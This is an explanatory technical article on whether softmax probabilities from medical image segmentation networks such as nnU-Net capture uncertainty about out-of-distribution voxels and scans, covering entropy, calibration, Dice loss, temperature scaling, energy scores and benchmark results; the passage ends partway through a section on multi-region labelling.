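# Uncertainty about out-of-distribution voxels in medical image segmentation, and whether softmax probabilities capture it

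## What does a segmentation network report for each voxel, and what counts as out of distribution?

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to which organ, lesion or other structure. Radiotherapy planners need these outlines to aim radiation at a tumour and away from healthy tissue, and researchers use them to measure volumes. Drawing them by hand takes a long time, so a neural network often draws the first version.

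A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of small volume elements called voxels. A segmentation network gives each voxel a class, such as liver, spleen or background, and a softmax probability between 0 and 1, which people often read as the network's confidence. Researchers call a scan out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data, for example because it shows a metal stent or a rare disease, or comes from a different scanner. A confidence score should drop on such input, but the softmax probability can stay close to 1.

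### From scan to label map

The standard design is the U-Net (2015), which has an encoder that shrinks the image step by step while extracting features and a decoder that expands the result back to full size. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019) presented nnU-Net, software that configures and trains a U-Net for a new dataset without manual tuning. Researchers still use it off the shelf, as in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025).

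One example is a network that outlines the liver and the spleen on an abdominal CT scan. In the liver dataset that Isensee and colleagues used, the median scan has 432 slices of 512 by 512 voxels, or about 113 million voxels. Before segmenting a CT scan, nnU-Net clips its intensities to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of labelled voxels in the training set, then subtracts the training mean and divides by the training standard deviation. Metal is far brighter than liver on CT, so a stent reaches the network as a cluster of voxels at the top of that range. nnU-Net instead normalises each MRI scan by its own mean and standard deviation, so a bright artefact in one corner changes the input values everywhere else.

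The software then resamples every scan by interpolating it to a common voxel spacing, because convolutional networks work on a grid and ignore the physical size of a voxel. The default spacing is the median of the training scans along each axis. The whole scan is usually too large for a graphics processor's memory, so a window slides across it in steps of half its width, cutting out overlapping patches. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, used patches of 256 by 256 by 28 voxels for chest CT.

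For every voxel in a patch, the last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class, the logit. Softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits at one voxel are 4 for liver, 1 for spleen and 0 for background. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. These probabilities always sum to 1 over the network's classes, so even a voxel inside a stent has all its probability divided among liver, spleen and background. A network for a single structure often has one logit $z$ per voxel and applies the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which equals a softmax over two classes with logits $z$ and 0. A logit of 2 gives the structure a probability of 0.88.

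An inner voxel lies in up to eight patches, and nnU-Net averages their softmax outputs with weights that are highest at the centre of each patch, because accuracy falls towards the borders. It also repeats the prediction on mirrored copies of the scan and, for new cases, averages over five networks, one from each round of cross-validation. The final "softmax probability" can therefore be an average of about 320 outputs (eight patches, eight mirrorings, five networks). Each voxel takes the class with the highest average. nnU-Net then deletes everything except the largest connected piece of a structure if doing so improved results on the training data, so a voxel can be labelled "background" and still have a liver probability of 0.9.

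A voxel's output depends on the intensities of many surrounding voxels as well as its own. Each convolution combines a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels, and after the image has been shrunk several times, one such neighbourhood spans a large part of the patch. This lets the network label two equally bright voxels differently, one as liver and one as spleen. Isensee and colleagues note that larger patches typically improve segmentation because they supply more context. A stent can therefore also affect the output for the ordinary tissue around it.

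### An unfamiliar voxel or an unfamiliar scan

"OOD voxel" can refer to two different situations. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier liver network whose outlines clinicians accepted in 96% of test cases. The two scans on which it did poorly contained things absent from its training data: ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and a stent. In a case like the stent, most of the scan is ordinary and a small region is unfamiliar.

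In *Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave a network the wrong type of MRI sequence. They had trained it to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on FLAIR images, then gave it T1-weighted images. The same tissues differ in brightness between the two sequences, so every voxel is out of distribution even though the anatomy is normal.

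A useful uncertainty map would have high values only at the stent, whereas the wrong sequence leaves no particular region to locate, so one warning for the whole scan would be enough. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), a competition on abdominal CT and brain MRI, ranks entries separately on locating unfamiliar regions and on flagging whole scans. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes an entry that came first in both. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) studies generated CT images, with stents as the unfamiliar object. It reduces each slice's uncertainty map to one number and tests whether slices with a stent score higher. Success on that test would not show whether the high values are on the stent itself.

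Even the local meaning of "out of distribution" has no sharp boundary. A network may have been trained on liver tissue but not on liver tissue next to a stent. Because the network uses context, its output for that tissue may be no more reliable than its output for the stent itself.

### Kinds of shift

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, sort the causes of out-of-distribution data into three groups. A contextual shift changes the imaging technique or the body region. A semantic shift introduces a new class of target, such as bacterial pneumonia when the network learned to outline Covid-19 lesions. A covariate shift keeps the target the same but changes the viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group. They count implants as a change of patient group, and they argue that semantic shift means little when the target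 is an organ, such as the liver, because the target class stays the same. This makes sense for a whole scan but fits individual voxels badly, because a stent is a new kind of object whatever the target.

The table lists typical clinical cases. Several come from *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public benchmark built from such shifts.

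| Change | Example | Unfamiliar voxels | Studied or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | A lung-nodule network receives chest CT from other scanners | All, often only slightly | Vasiliuk and colleagues |
| New population | A hippocampus network receives scans of elderly people, some with Alzheimer's disease | Mainly where anatomy differs | González and colleagues |
| Unseen disease | A multiple sclerosis network receives scans with brain tumours | The tumour and the tissue it displaces | Lambert and colleagues |
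| Implant | A liver network receives a scan with a stent | The stent and its surroundings | Woodland and colleagues |
| Artefact | The patient moves during an MRI scan | Part of the scan or all of it | Lambert and colleagues |
| Wrong body part | A lung-nodule network receives a head CT | All | Vasiliuk and colleagues |

Not all researchers would call all of these OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that in general computer vision, OOD detection aims to detect new classes, and an image that differs only in lighting, style or quality counts as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) object that privacy rules and small datasets limit training in medicine, so a network may never learn to handle such changes in appearance, and detecting them can then matter more.

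Papers also grade shifts as near or far, but they define these terms differently. González and colleagues reserve "far" for input sent to the network by mistake, such as a colon scan for a lung network, and regard mildly distorted copies of ordinary scans as near. For a network that classifies T1-weighted brain MRI, Gutbrod and colleagues count hearts and abdomens as far and CT scans of the same patients' brains as near. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) treats unseen classes from the same dataset as near and a change of imaging modality as far. *MARVEL* (2026) uses photographs of everyday objects as its far-OOD set. A high score on far-OOD data may therefore show only that a method can distinguish a retina from a street scene, not that it can detect a shift caused by a new scanner.

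There is also no natural boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. *MID* (2026) measures how far a set of images and their masks lies from a reference set of 1,105 CT scans. A held-out set of 123 scans from the same source scored 0.011 instead of zero because samples are finite. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold for any detector.

Woodland and colleagues use the term OOD for a different concept. They label a scan OOD if the network segments it poorly, normally with an overlap below 95%. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that every scan at a new hospital is technically OOD, while only some of the segmentations may fail.

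### Types of uncertainty

A voxel on the border of the liver may contain half liver and half fat. Experts will disagree about how to label it, and more scans of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image or its labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable further training data would reduce it. Uncertainty about unfamiliar input is epistemic. In the case of the stent, training on scans with stents would reduce it.

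A common measure of uncertainty at a voxel is the entropy of its class probabilities, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal. The liver voxel with shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 has an entropy of 0.27, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Where there are several predictions, for example from five networks, researchers average the probabilities first and call the result predictive entropy. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, give the usual decomposition:

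predictive entropy = mutual information + expected entropy

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the rest of the predictive entropy, which comes from disagreement between the predictions, and represents epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give liver a probability of 0.5, the predictive entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero because they agree. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average probability and predictive entropy are the same, but 0.37 of that entropy is now mutual information. A single softmax output can't be split this way because there is no other prediction to compare it with. Its entropy reflects total uncertainty, as Vasiliuk and colleagues note, whereas unfamiliarity concerns only the epistemic part.

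### The numbers in the literature

The Dice score measures how well a segmentation $A$ matches a reference outline $B$. It is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two sizes, and it runs from 0 to 1. Two outlines of 1,000 voxels each that share 800 have a Dice score of 0.8.

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, of all the voxels given a probability of 0.8, 80% should have the correct label. Calibration describes a whole collection of voxels, so it guarantees little about any one scan. A network that gave every voxel a probability of 0.8 and labelled 80% of them correctly would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would not help identify unfamiliar scans.

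To test OOD detection, researchers give each scan an OOD score, which should be higher the less the scan resembles the training data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD scan scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one; guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD scans accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution scans. If 6 out of 20 OOD scans are accepted, FPR95 is 0.30. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.95.

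Papers differ in which scans they treat as "positive", so readers need to check this before comparing false positive rates. Lambert and colleagues treat OOD scans as positive. González and colleagues define a false positive as an OOD scan that the system accepts, which makes in-distribution scans the positive class. AUROC is the same under either convention if the direction of the score is also reversed, but the false positive rate is not. Woodland and colleagues treat OOD scans as positive and set the threshold to catch 90% of them, so their false positive rate is the share of in-distribution scans that the system flags. A rate of 0.30 would therefore mean that the system flagged 30% of in-distribution scans in their paper, but that it accepted 30% of OOD scans in González and colleagues' paper. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class for AUROC but set their FPR threshold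 by the share of in-distribution data that the system accepts.

All these detection tests need one score per scan, but softmax gives one set of probabilities per voxel, so an aggregation rule has to combine them. The simplest rule is the mean over all voxels, which Lambert and colleagues and González and colleagues both use, although it varies with the size of the segmented object. Vasiliuk and colleagues average softmax entropy only over the voxels that the network has labelled as target. If there are none, they assign the scan a score of 0, the lowest possible OOD score.

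## Why can softmax be confident about tissue the network has never seen?

A liver network whose training set contained no stents can label a stent voxel "liver" with a probability of 0.99. The causes are the softmax formula, the training loss, and the way networks extrapolate beyond their training data.

### No output for "none of these"

Because softmax probabilities sum to 1, the highest of the three for liver, spleen and background is always at least 1/3 (or 1/2 with only two classes). The closest the network can get to "none of these" is to give every class the same probability. But that is also the correct output for a familiar voxel that is equally likely to belong to any of the classes, so if a stent voxel got equal probabilities, they wouldn't distinguish it from an ordinary ambiguous voxel.

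The network learned its "background" class from the ribs, fat, bowel and air in its training scans, so that class may not cover a stent, which is none of these. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an explicit class for unfamiliar input in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell pictures of keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A liver network may label a stent as background because the stent can be as bright as bone after nnU-Net's clipping, but nothing in the training guarantees this.

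Li and colleagues also give the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Similarly, the features that distinguish liver from spleen may not distinguish liver from metal.

### What the training loss determines

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy: at each voxel, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Suppose the training scans contain 100 voxels that the network cannot tell apart, and experts labelled 70 of them as liver. If the network gives all of them a liver probability of $p$, the average loss is

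$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of liver labels. In *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice*, Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) derive the same result for any true probability. Cross-entropy training therefore pushes the softmax output towards $p(\text{class} \mid \text{image})$, which is the justification for reading that output as a confidence.

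The justification holds only where there were training voxels, because the loss is averaged only over those voxels. Two networks could produce identical outputs on every training scan, yet at a stent voxel one could give liver a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99. Their training losses would be equal, so cross-entropy provides no reason to prefer either.

A voxel on the blurred edge of the liver, where experts disagree, might correctly get a liver probability of 0.5, while a voxel inside an implant in the same scan gets 0.99. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.06. A rule that flags high-entropy voxels would flag the edge and accept the implant, the opposite of what is needed to find unfamiliar tissue.

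Li and colleagues call these two quantities label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty. To show that the two differ, they used ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. These photographs are familiar because they come from the same collection as the training images, but their correct label is ambiguous. Scores based on the logits separated them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

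### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels in the division. The liver voxel from the previous section had logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a liver probability of 0.936. Logits of −1, −4 and −5 give the same probability, even though every class now has a low score. If low logits for all classes are a sign of unfamiliar tissue, the softmax probabilities don't preserve that information.

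Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, but once a difference is large, increasing it further barely changes the probabilities. With two classes, logits of 4 and −2 give the first class a probability of 0.9975, and doubling them to 8 and −4 gives 0.999994. The second pair reflects the same pattern of evidence at twice the strength, and an input far outside the normal range can strengthen it further.

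### Confidence far from the training data

Most segmentation networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, or leaky ReLU, which only shrinks them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks can assign a softmax probability close to 1 to extreme inputs.

Such a network cuts the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region $l$, the logits are an affine function of the input:

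$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

If all the intensities of an image $x$ are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the scaled image eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of the region's matrix $V^l$ for class $k$. The gap between the highest logit and each of the others therefore grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition.

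They also measured how much random noise had to be scaled up before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour images.

Softmax alone does not make a network confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. All the logits then approach zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability, about 0.33 each if there are three classes.

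The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images with a fixed intensity range. nnU-Net's clipping gives CT scans such a range. To test the bounded case, Hein and colleagues forced the values of their scaled noise images back into the valid range. In all four networks, at least 98.7% of these images still had a confidence above 95%. This experiment shows that high confidence on noise is possible within the normal range too, but the theorem does not prove it.

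A second obstacle is that nnU-Net applies instance normalisation after its convolutions, subtracting each feature map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Multiplying a whole patch by a constant therefore has almost no effect, and the network is no longer affine within regions. The proof does cover ReLU networks with batch normalisation, because batch normalisation uses fixed means and standard deviations at test time.

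In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) study a narrower shift in which only one input value becomes extreme, such as a blood measurement in a patient's record. They assume that the matrix for the final region has no zero entries, so that the value affects every logit. The class probabilities then converge to fixed values. If the entries for that input also differ between classes, the probability of one class converges to 1. Predictive entropy also approaches a constant, as does mutual information when there are several networks. These constants need not be low, but neither measure keeps rising as the input moves further away.

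The assumption can fail, such as when a decision boundary runs parallel to the direction of the shift. In one two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a matrix with a zero entry. A single extreme value also resembles a faulty laboratory result more than a stent, which changes many neighbouring voxels at once. For scans, the two proofs are mainly evidence that a ReLU network has no built-in mechanism that makes confidence fall with distance, and they do not imply that every stent voxel will reach 0.99.

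### Dice loss and calibration

The argument so far has assumed cross-entropy training. In a scan where the target fills a tiny share of the voxels, though, background dominates that loss, so many researchers train on the soft Dice loss instead. It is one minus the Dice score, with the network's probabilities $p_i$ in place of hard labels:

$$1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i + \sum_i y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a target voxel and 0 otherwise. Bertels and colleagues analysed which probabilities minimise this loss when part of the structure is uncertain. For example, a tumour might have a core of 1,000 voxels that certainly belong to it and a rim of 1,000 voxels that either all belong to it, with probability 0.6, or all don't. If the network gives the rim its true probability of 0.6, the expected soft Dice score is 0.841. If it gives the rim a probability of 1, the expected score rises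 to 0.867. The best output for a single uncertain region is always 0 or 1, and it switches at a true probability of 0.5. With several independent regions, it switches at a lower probability, so the network tends to overestimate the volume.

Their trained networks showed the effect, for example when outlining the core of a stroke from CT perfusion images. After soft Dice training, rounding the probabilities of their largest U-Net to 0 or 1 barely changed the mean volume error, from 6.46 to 6.37 ml. After cross-entropy training, rounding changed it from 3.57 to −6.22 ml, because many voxels had intermediate probabilities.

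*Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the training gradients. Among the 100 voxels that the network cannot tell apart, the 70 liver voxels push the predicted liver probability $p$ up and the 30 others push it down. Under cross-entropy, these gradients balance at $p = 0.7$. Under Dice loss, every gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is the same for both groups, so the stronger group keeps moving $p$ until it is close to 0 or 1. The factor is almost zero for confident predictions, so a confident mistake contributes very little to later training.

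In *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation* (2019), Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues compared the two losses on MRI of the brain, heart and prostate. For each task, they trained a small U-Net 100 times with each loss. They measured calibration near the target structures, since easy background voxels would otherwise hide the differences. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups voxels by predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct labels.

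| Task | Training loss | NLL | ECE | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | Cross-entropy | 0.52 | 8.1% | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| Brain tumour | Dice | 0.62 | 13.2% | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Prostate | Cross-entropy | 0.40 | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Prostate | Dice | 0.74 | 5.7% | 0.88 |

The brain rows give the range over three parts of the tumour. Dice training produced better outlines in both tasks but a worse NLL. For the prostate, its NLL of 0.74 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.48 for the correct class, compared with 0.67 for cross-entropy training.

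Mehrtash and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy gives better calibration on all three tasks, but their results support this less firmly than they claim. On the prostate task, the Dice-trained network had the lower ECE. The calibration figures for the Dice-trained heart network are identical to those for the brain, including the confidence intervals. This suggests a copying error, so the table above omits the heart. They also weighted the classes in the cross-entropy loss by inverse frequency, which means that predicting the true probability no longer minimizes the loss. If the target made up 5% of voxels, for example, the best prediction for a voxel with a true probability of 0.1 would be 0.68. Their comparison may therefore understate how well unweighted cross-entropy calibrates a network.

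Lux and colleagues found the same pattern more recently on breast masses in mammograms, with an NLL of 0.019 for cross-entropy, 0.057 for Dice loss and 0.033 for their sum. The sum matters in practice because nnU-Net trains on it. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, used the sum as their baseline and still found overconfidence, which they reduced by adding a calibration term to the loss.

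Dice loss is still a reasonable way to train for accurate outlines. *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (2023) shows that minimising it is a sound way to obtain a high Dice score, even though, with noisy labels, the outputs are not in general estimates of the probability at each voxel. But an output of 0.99 from a network trained this way may be too high even on ordinary liver.

### Can temperature scaling repair the scores?

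Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides all logits by one number $T$, which the developer chooses on validation scans after training. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With $T = 2$, the implant voxel's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91 and the edge voxel's stays at 0.5.

The implant is still the more confident of the two, and with two classes no temperature can change that. If $g$ is the gap between the logits, the higher probability is

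$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|g|/T}}$$

For any positive $T$, a larger gap gives a higher probability. The voxels therefore keep their order of confidence, and the AUROC for finding unfamiliar voxels stays the same.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which voxels rank as more confident. A voxel with logits of 4, 1 and −9 has a highest probability of 0.953 at $T = 1$, below the 0.965 of a voxel with logits of 4, 0 and 0. At $T = 2$ the order reverses, with probabilities of 0.817 and 0.787. Scores for whole scans can change order even with two classes, because averaging the rescaled values may not preserve the order of the original averages. Temperature can therefore alter a detection result in these cases, but nothing in the method makes unfamiliar voxels in particular rank as less confident.

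Barfoot and colleagues note another limit, which is that so few parameters cannot correct for the context of an individual voxel or scan. Lux and colleagues add that such corrections degrade when the data shift, which is to be expected because the developer chose $T$ on familiar scans. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also still applies with a fixed temperature, because if the gap between logits grows without limit, so does the gap divided by $T$.

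### Does the energy score recover what softmax loses?

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to work with the logits directly. At a temperature of 1, their energy score is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$. Higher energy counts as less familiar. The score keeps the overall level that softmax discards. The logits 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, while −1, −4 and −5 have an energy of 0.93, although their softmax probabilities are the same. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. On familiar input the energy tends to be lower and the highest logit higher, so the two partly cancel.

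The paper illustrates this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had similar softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but different energies, −11.19 and −7.11. Across six outside datasets, using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 0.51 to 0.33. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

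The energy score also has weaknesses. Cross-entropy does not change when every logit for an input shifts by the same amount, so the training loss does not fix the overall logit level, which the score relies on. Whether that level is low on unfamiliar input depends on the features the network happens to have learned. The score can also fail on extreme inputs. If the highest logit rises as the input moves away from the training data, the energy falls and the input appears more familiar.

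For segmentation networks with a single sigmoid output, the energy score adds no information beyond the predicted probability. The second logit is always 0, so the energy equals $\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the target. Ordinary background voxels would therefore get the highest energy in the scan.

### Why softmax confidence often falls anyway

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the simplest detector, still the standard baseline, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It treats a low maximum softmax probability as a sign of an error or an unfamiliar input. They warned that this probability is misleading in isolation because it is often high on wrong and out-of-distribution examples. The detector works as long as the probability is lower on those examples than on correctly classified, familiar ones.

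Hein and colleagues' results show the difference between the level of confidence and how it ranks images. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. A confidence of 0.80 is far too high for a picture that belongs to none of the classes, but ranking images by confidence still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, tried to explain why this works as well as it does. Across common image benchmarks, softmax confidence reaches an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Their explanation starts from the last layer, which computes the logit of class $k$ as

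$$\|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature values for the input, $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Training produces features that respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains less of these patterns, so $z$ is shorter, or combines them in an unusual way, so $z$ does not point toward any class's weights. Either change tends to reduce the gaps between logits, which lowers confidence. A shorter $z$ has the same effect as a higher temperature, except that this temperature varies with the input.

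The second effect depends on how the network arranges its classes. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks have weight vectors of similar length, spread almost evenly in different directions, which leaves a large low-confidence area between the classes. To test whether this matters, they fixed the last layer in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three handwritten digits. All versions classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only those with an even or freely learned arrangement were good at detecting pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution.

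In another experiment, researchers fed more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit-recognition network. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits. This is evidence against the idea that a deep network is confident about arbitrary input, at least when nobody searches for inputs that fool it.

They then estimated how much different causes contribute to detection failures. For networks trained from scratch on five image datasets, the average AUROC was 0.884, which is 11.6 points short of perfect. They attributed 7.4 of those points to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar image and a familiar one produce nearly the same last-layer features. No score that uses only those features can separate such a pair. They attributed the other 4.2 points to unfamiliar images landing in high-confidence areas, including cases where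 ambiguous training images occupied the low-confidence area. If their model of the familiar features was poor, the share they assigned to overlap is too large.

Segmentation is a harder setting for this mechanism. Pearce and colleagues tested whether softmax confidence could separate datasets with little ambiguity from unrelated images, and they caution that it may be less effective on other kinds of shift. Every organ surface in a scan contains ambiguous voxels, and an unfamiliar voxel stands out only if the network is less confident about it than about nearly all of them. A new scanner also leaves most of the anatomy recognisable. A stent voxel may still produce strong liver features because the network also uses the surrounding liver to classify it.

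What softmax estimates becomes clearer when the probability that a voxel $x$ with its surroundings is liver is written out in full:

$$p(\text{liver} \mid x) = p(\text{liver} \mid x, \text{familiar})\,p(\text{familiar} \mid x) + p(\text{liver} \mid x, \text{unfamiliar})\,p(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)$$

A well-calibrated softmax output estimates only $p(\text{liver} \mid x, \text{familiar})$. For a stent, $p(\text{familiar} \mid x)$ is close to zero, so the probability of liver depends almost entirely on the second term, and the training scans contain no information about it. The drop in confidence that Pearce and colleagues describe can be a weak sign that a voxel is unfamiliar, but it is a side effect of the learned features. Its size depends on the network and the shift, so researchers have to measure it on shifted scans.

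## How well do softmax scores flag shifted scans in experiments?

Lambert and colleagues used their multiple sclerosis networks to measure the drop in confidence. They gathered scans of 143 people from three public datasets, trained on 93 and kept the other 50 as familiar test scans. They compared these 50 with 14 kinds of unfamiliar scan. Eight kinds were synthetic, made by using software to corrupt each test scan once per kind, which gave 400 images. The other six kinds were real scans, such as those of patients with brain tumours.

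The networks were 3D U-Nets trained with Dice loss, in two versions. The lesion-only version segmented just the lesions. The multi-region version also segmented six other regions: white matter and grey matter in both the upper and lower brain, the brain stem and the cerebrospinal fluid. An automatic tool supplied the labels for these regions. The softmax results are averages over five training runs.

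The softmax results use Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum-probability baseline, averaged over the whole volume. The table also gives results for a feature-distance method, which measures how far the network's features for a scan are from its features for the training scans.

| Change to the scan | Softmax AUROC, lesion-only | Softmax AUROC, multi-region | Feature-distance AUROC, lesion-only | Lesion Dice, lesion-only |
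|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (familiar scans) | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| Lower resolution | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Uneven brightness | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Motion | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Spikes (stripes across the image) | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Noise | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Ghosting (faint copies of the anatomy) | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Truncation | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
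| Wrong scale | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| T1-weighted sequence | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| T1-weighted sequence with contrast agent | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Brain tumours | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – |
| Skull not removed | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Other dataset (ISBI 2015) | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Other dataset (MSSEG-2) | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |

### Corrupted scans that look more certain

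Softmax scores from the lesion-only network were close to useless for flagging shifted scans. Their AUROC averaged 0.43 over the 14 changes and was below 0.5 for nine of them.

The AUROC of 0.15 for spikes means that when a spiked scan is paired with a familiar one, the network is more confident about the spiked scan 85% of the time, even though its average Dice score is 0.19 on spiked scans and 0.67 on familiar ones. A system that sent the most uncertain scans to a radiologist would mostly send familiar ones and miss most of the spiked ones. The network was also usually more confident about T1-weighted images taken after an injection of contrast agent than about familiar scans (AUROC 0.31), even though its lesion outlines on those images had no overlap with the true lesions.

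Reversing the score, so that unusually high confidence is the warning, would improve detection of scans with spikes but worsen it for scans with uneven brightness and the MSSEG-2 scans, where the AUROC was above 0.5. Whether shifted scans received higher or lower confidence than familiar ones also varied between training runs of the same design. For noisy scans, the AUROC was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so one retrained network could be more confident on noisy scans than on familiar ones and the next less confident. With the multi-region network, the standard deviation was never above 0.03.

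Other methods that rely on the network's output did little better on the lesion-only task. Lambert and colleagues also scored scans by how much the predictions of five separately trained networks differed. This score reached an AUROC of 0.96 on brain tumours and 0.86 on plain T1-weighted images, but 0.45 to 0.68 on the other 12 changes. The pattern was similar when the score compared 20 predictions from one network with parts of it randomly switched off. With the multi-region networks, the five-network score had an AUROC of at least 0.88 on every change except uneven brightness (0.74) and truncation (0.67).

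Karimi and Gholipour (2020) had earlier reported the same weakness in *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*. Their own method separated familiar from unfamiliar scans perfectly in all three experiments, while a detector based on prediction uncertainty performed poorly.

### Why did labelling more of the brain help?

The extra labels did not improve the lesion outlines. The Dice score on familiar scans was 0.68 instead of 0.67, and it stayed at 0.00 on both T1-weighted sequences. But the softmax score now separated these failures from familiar scans perfectly.

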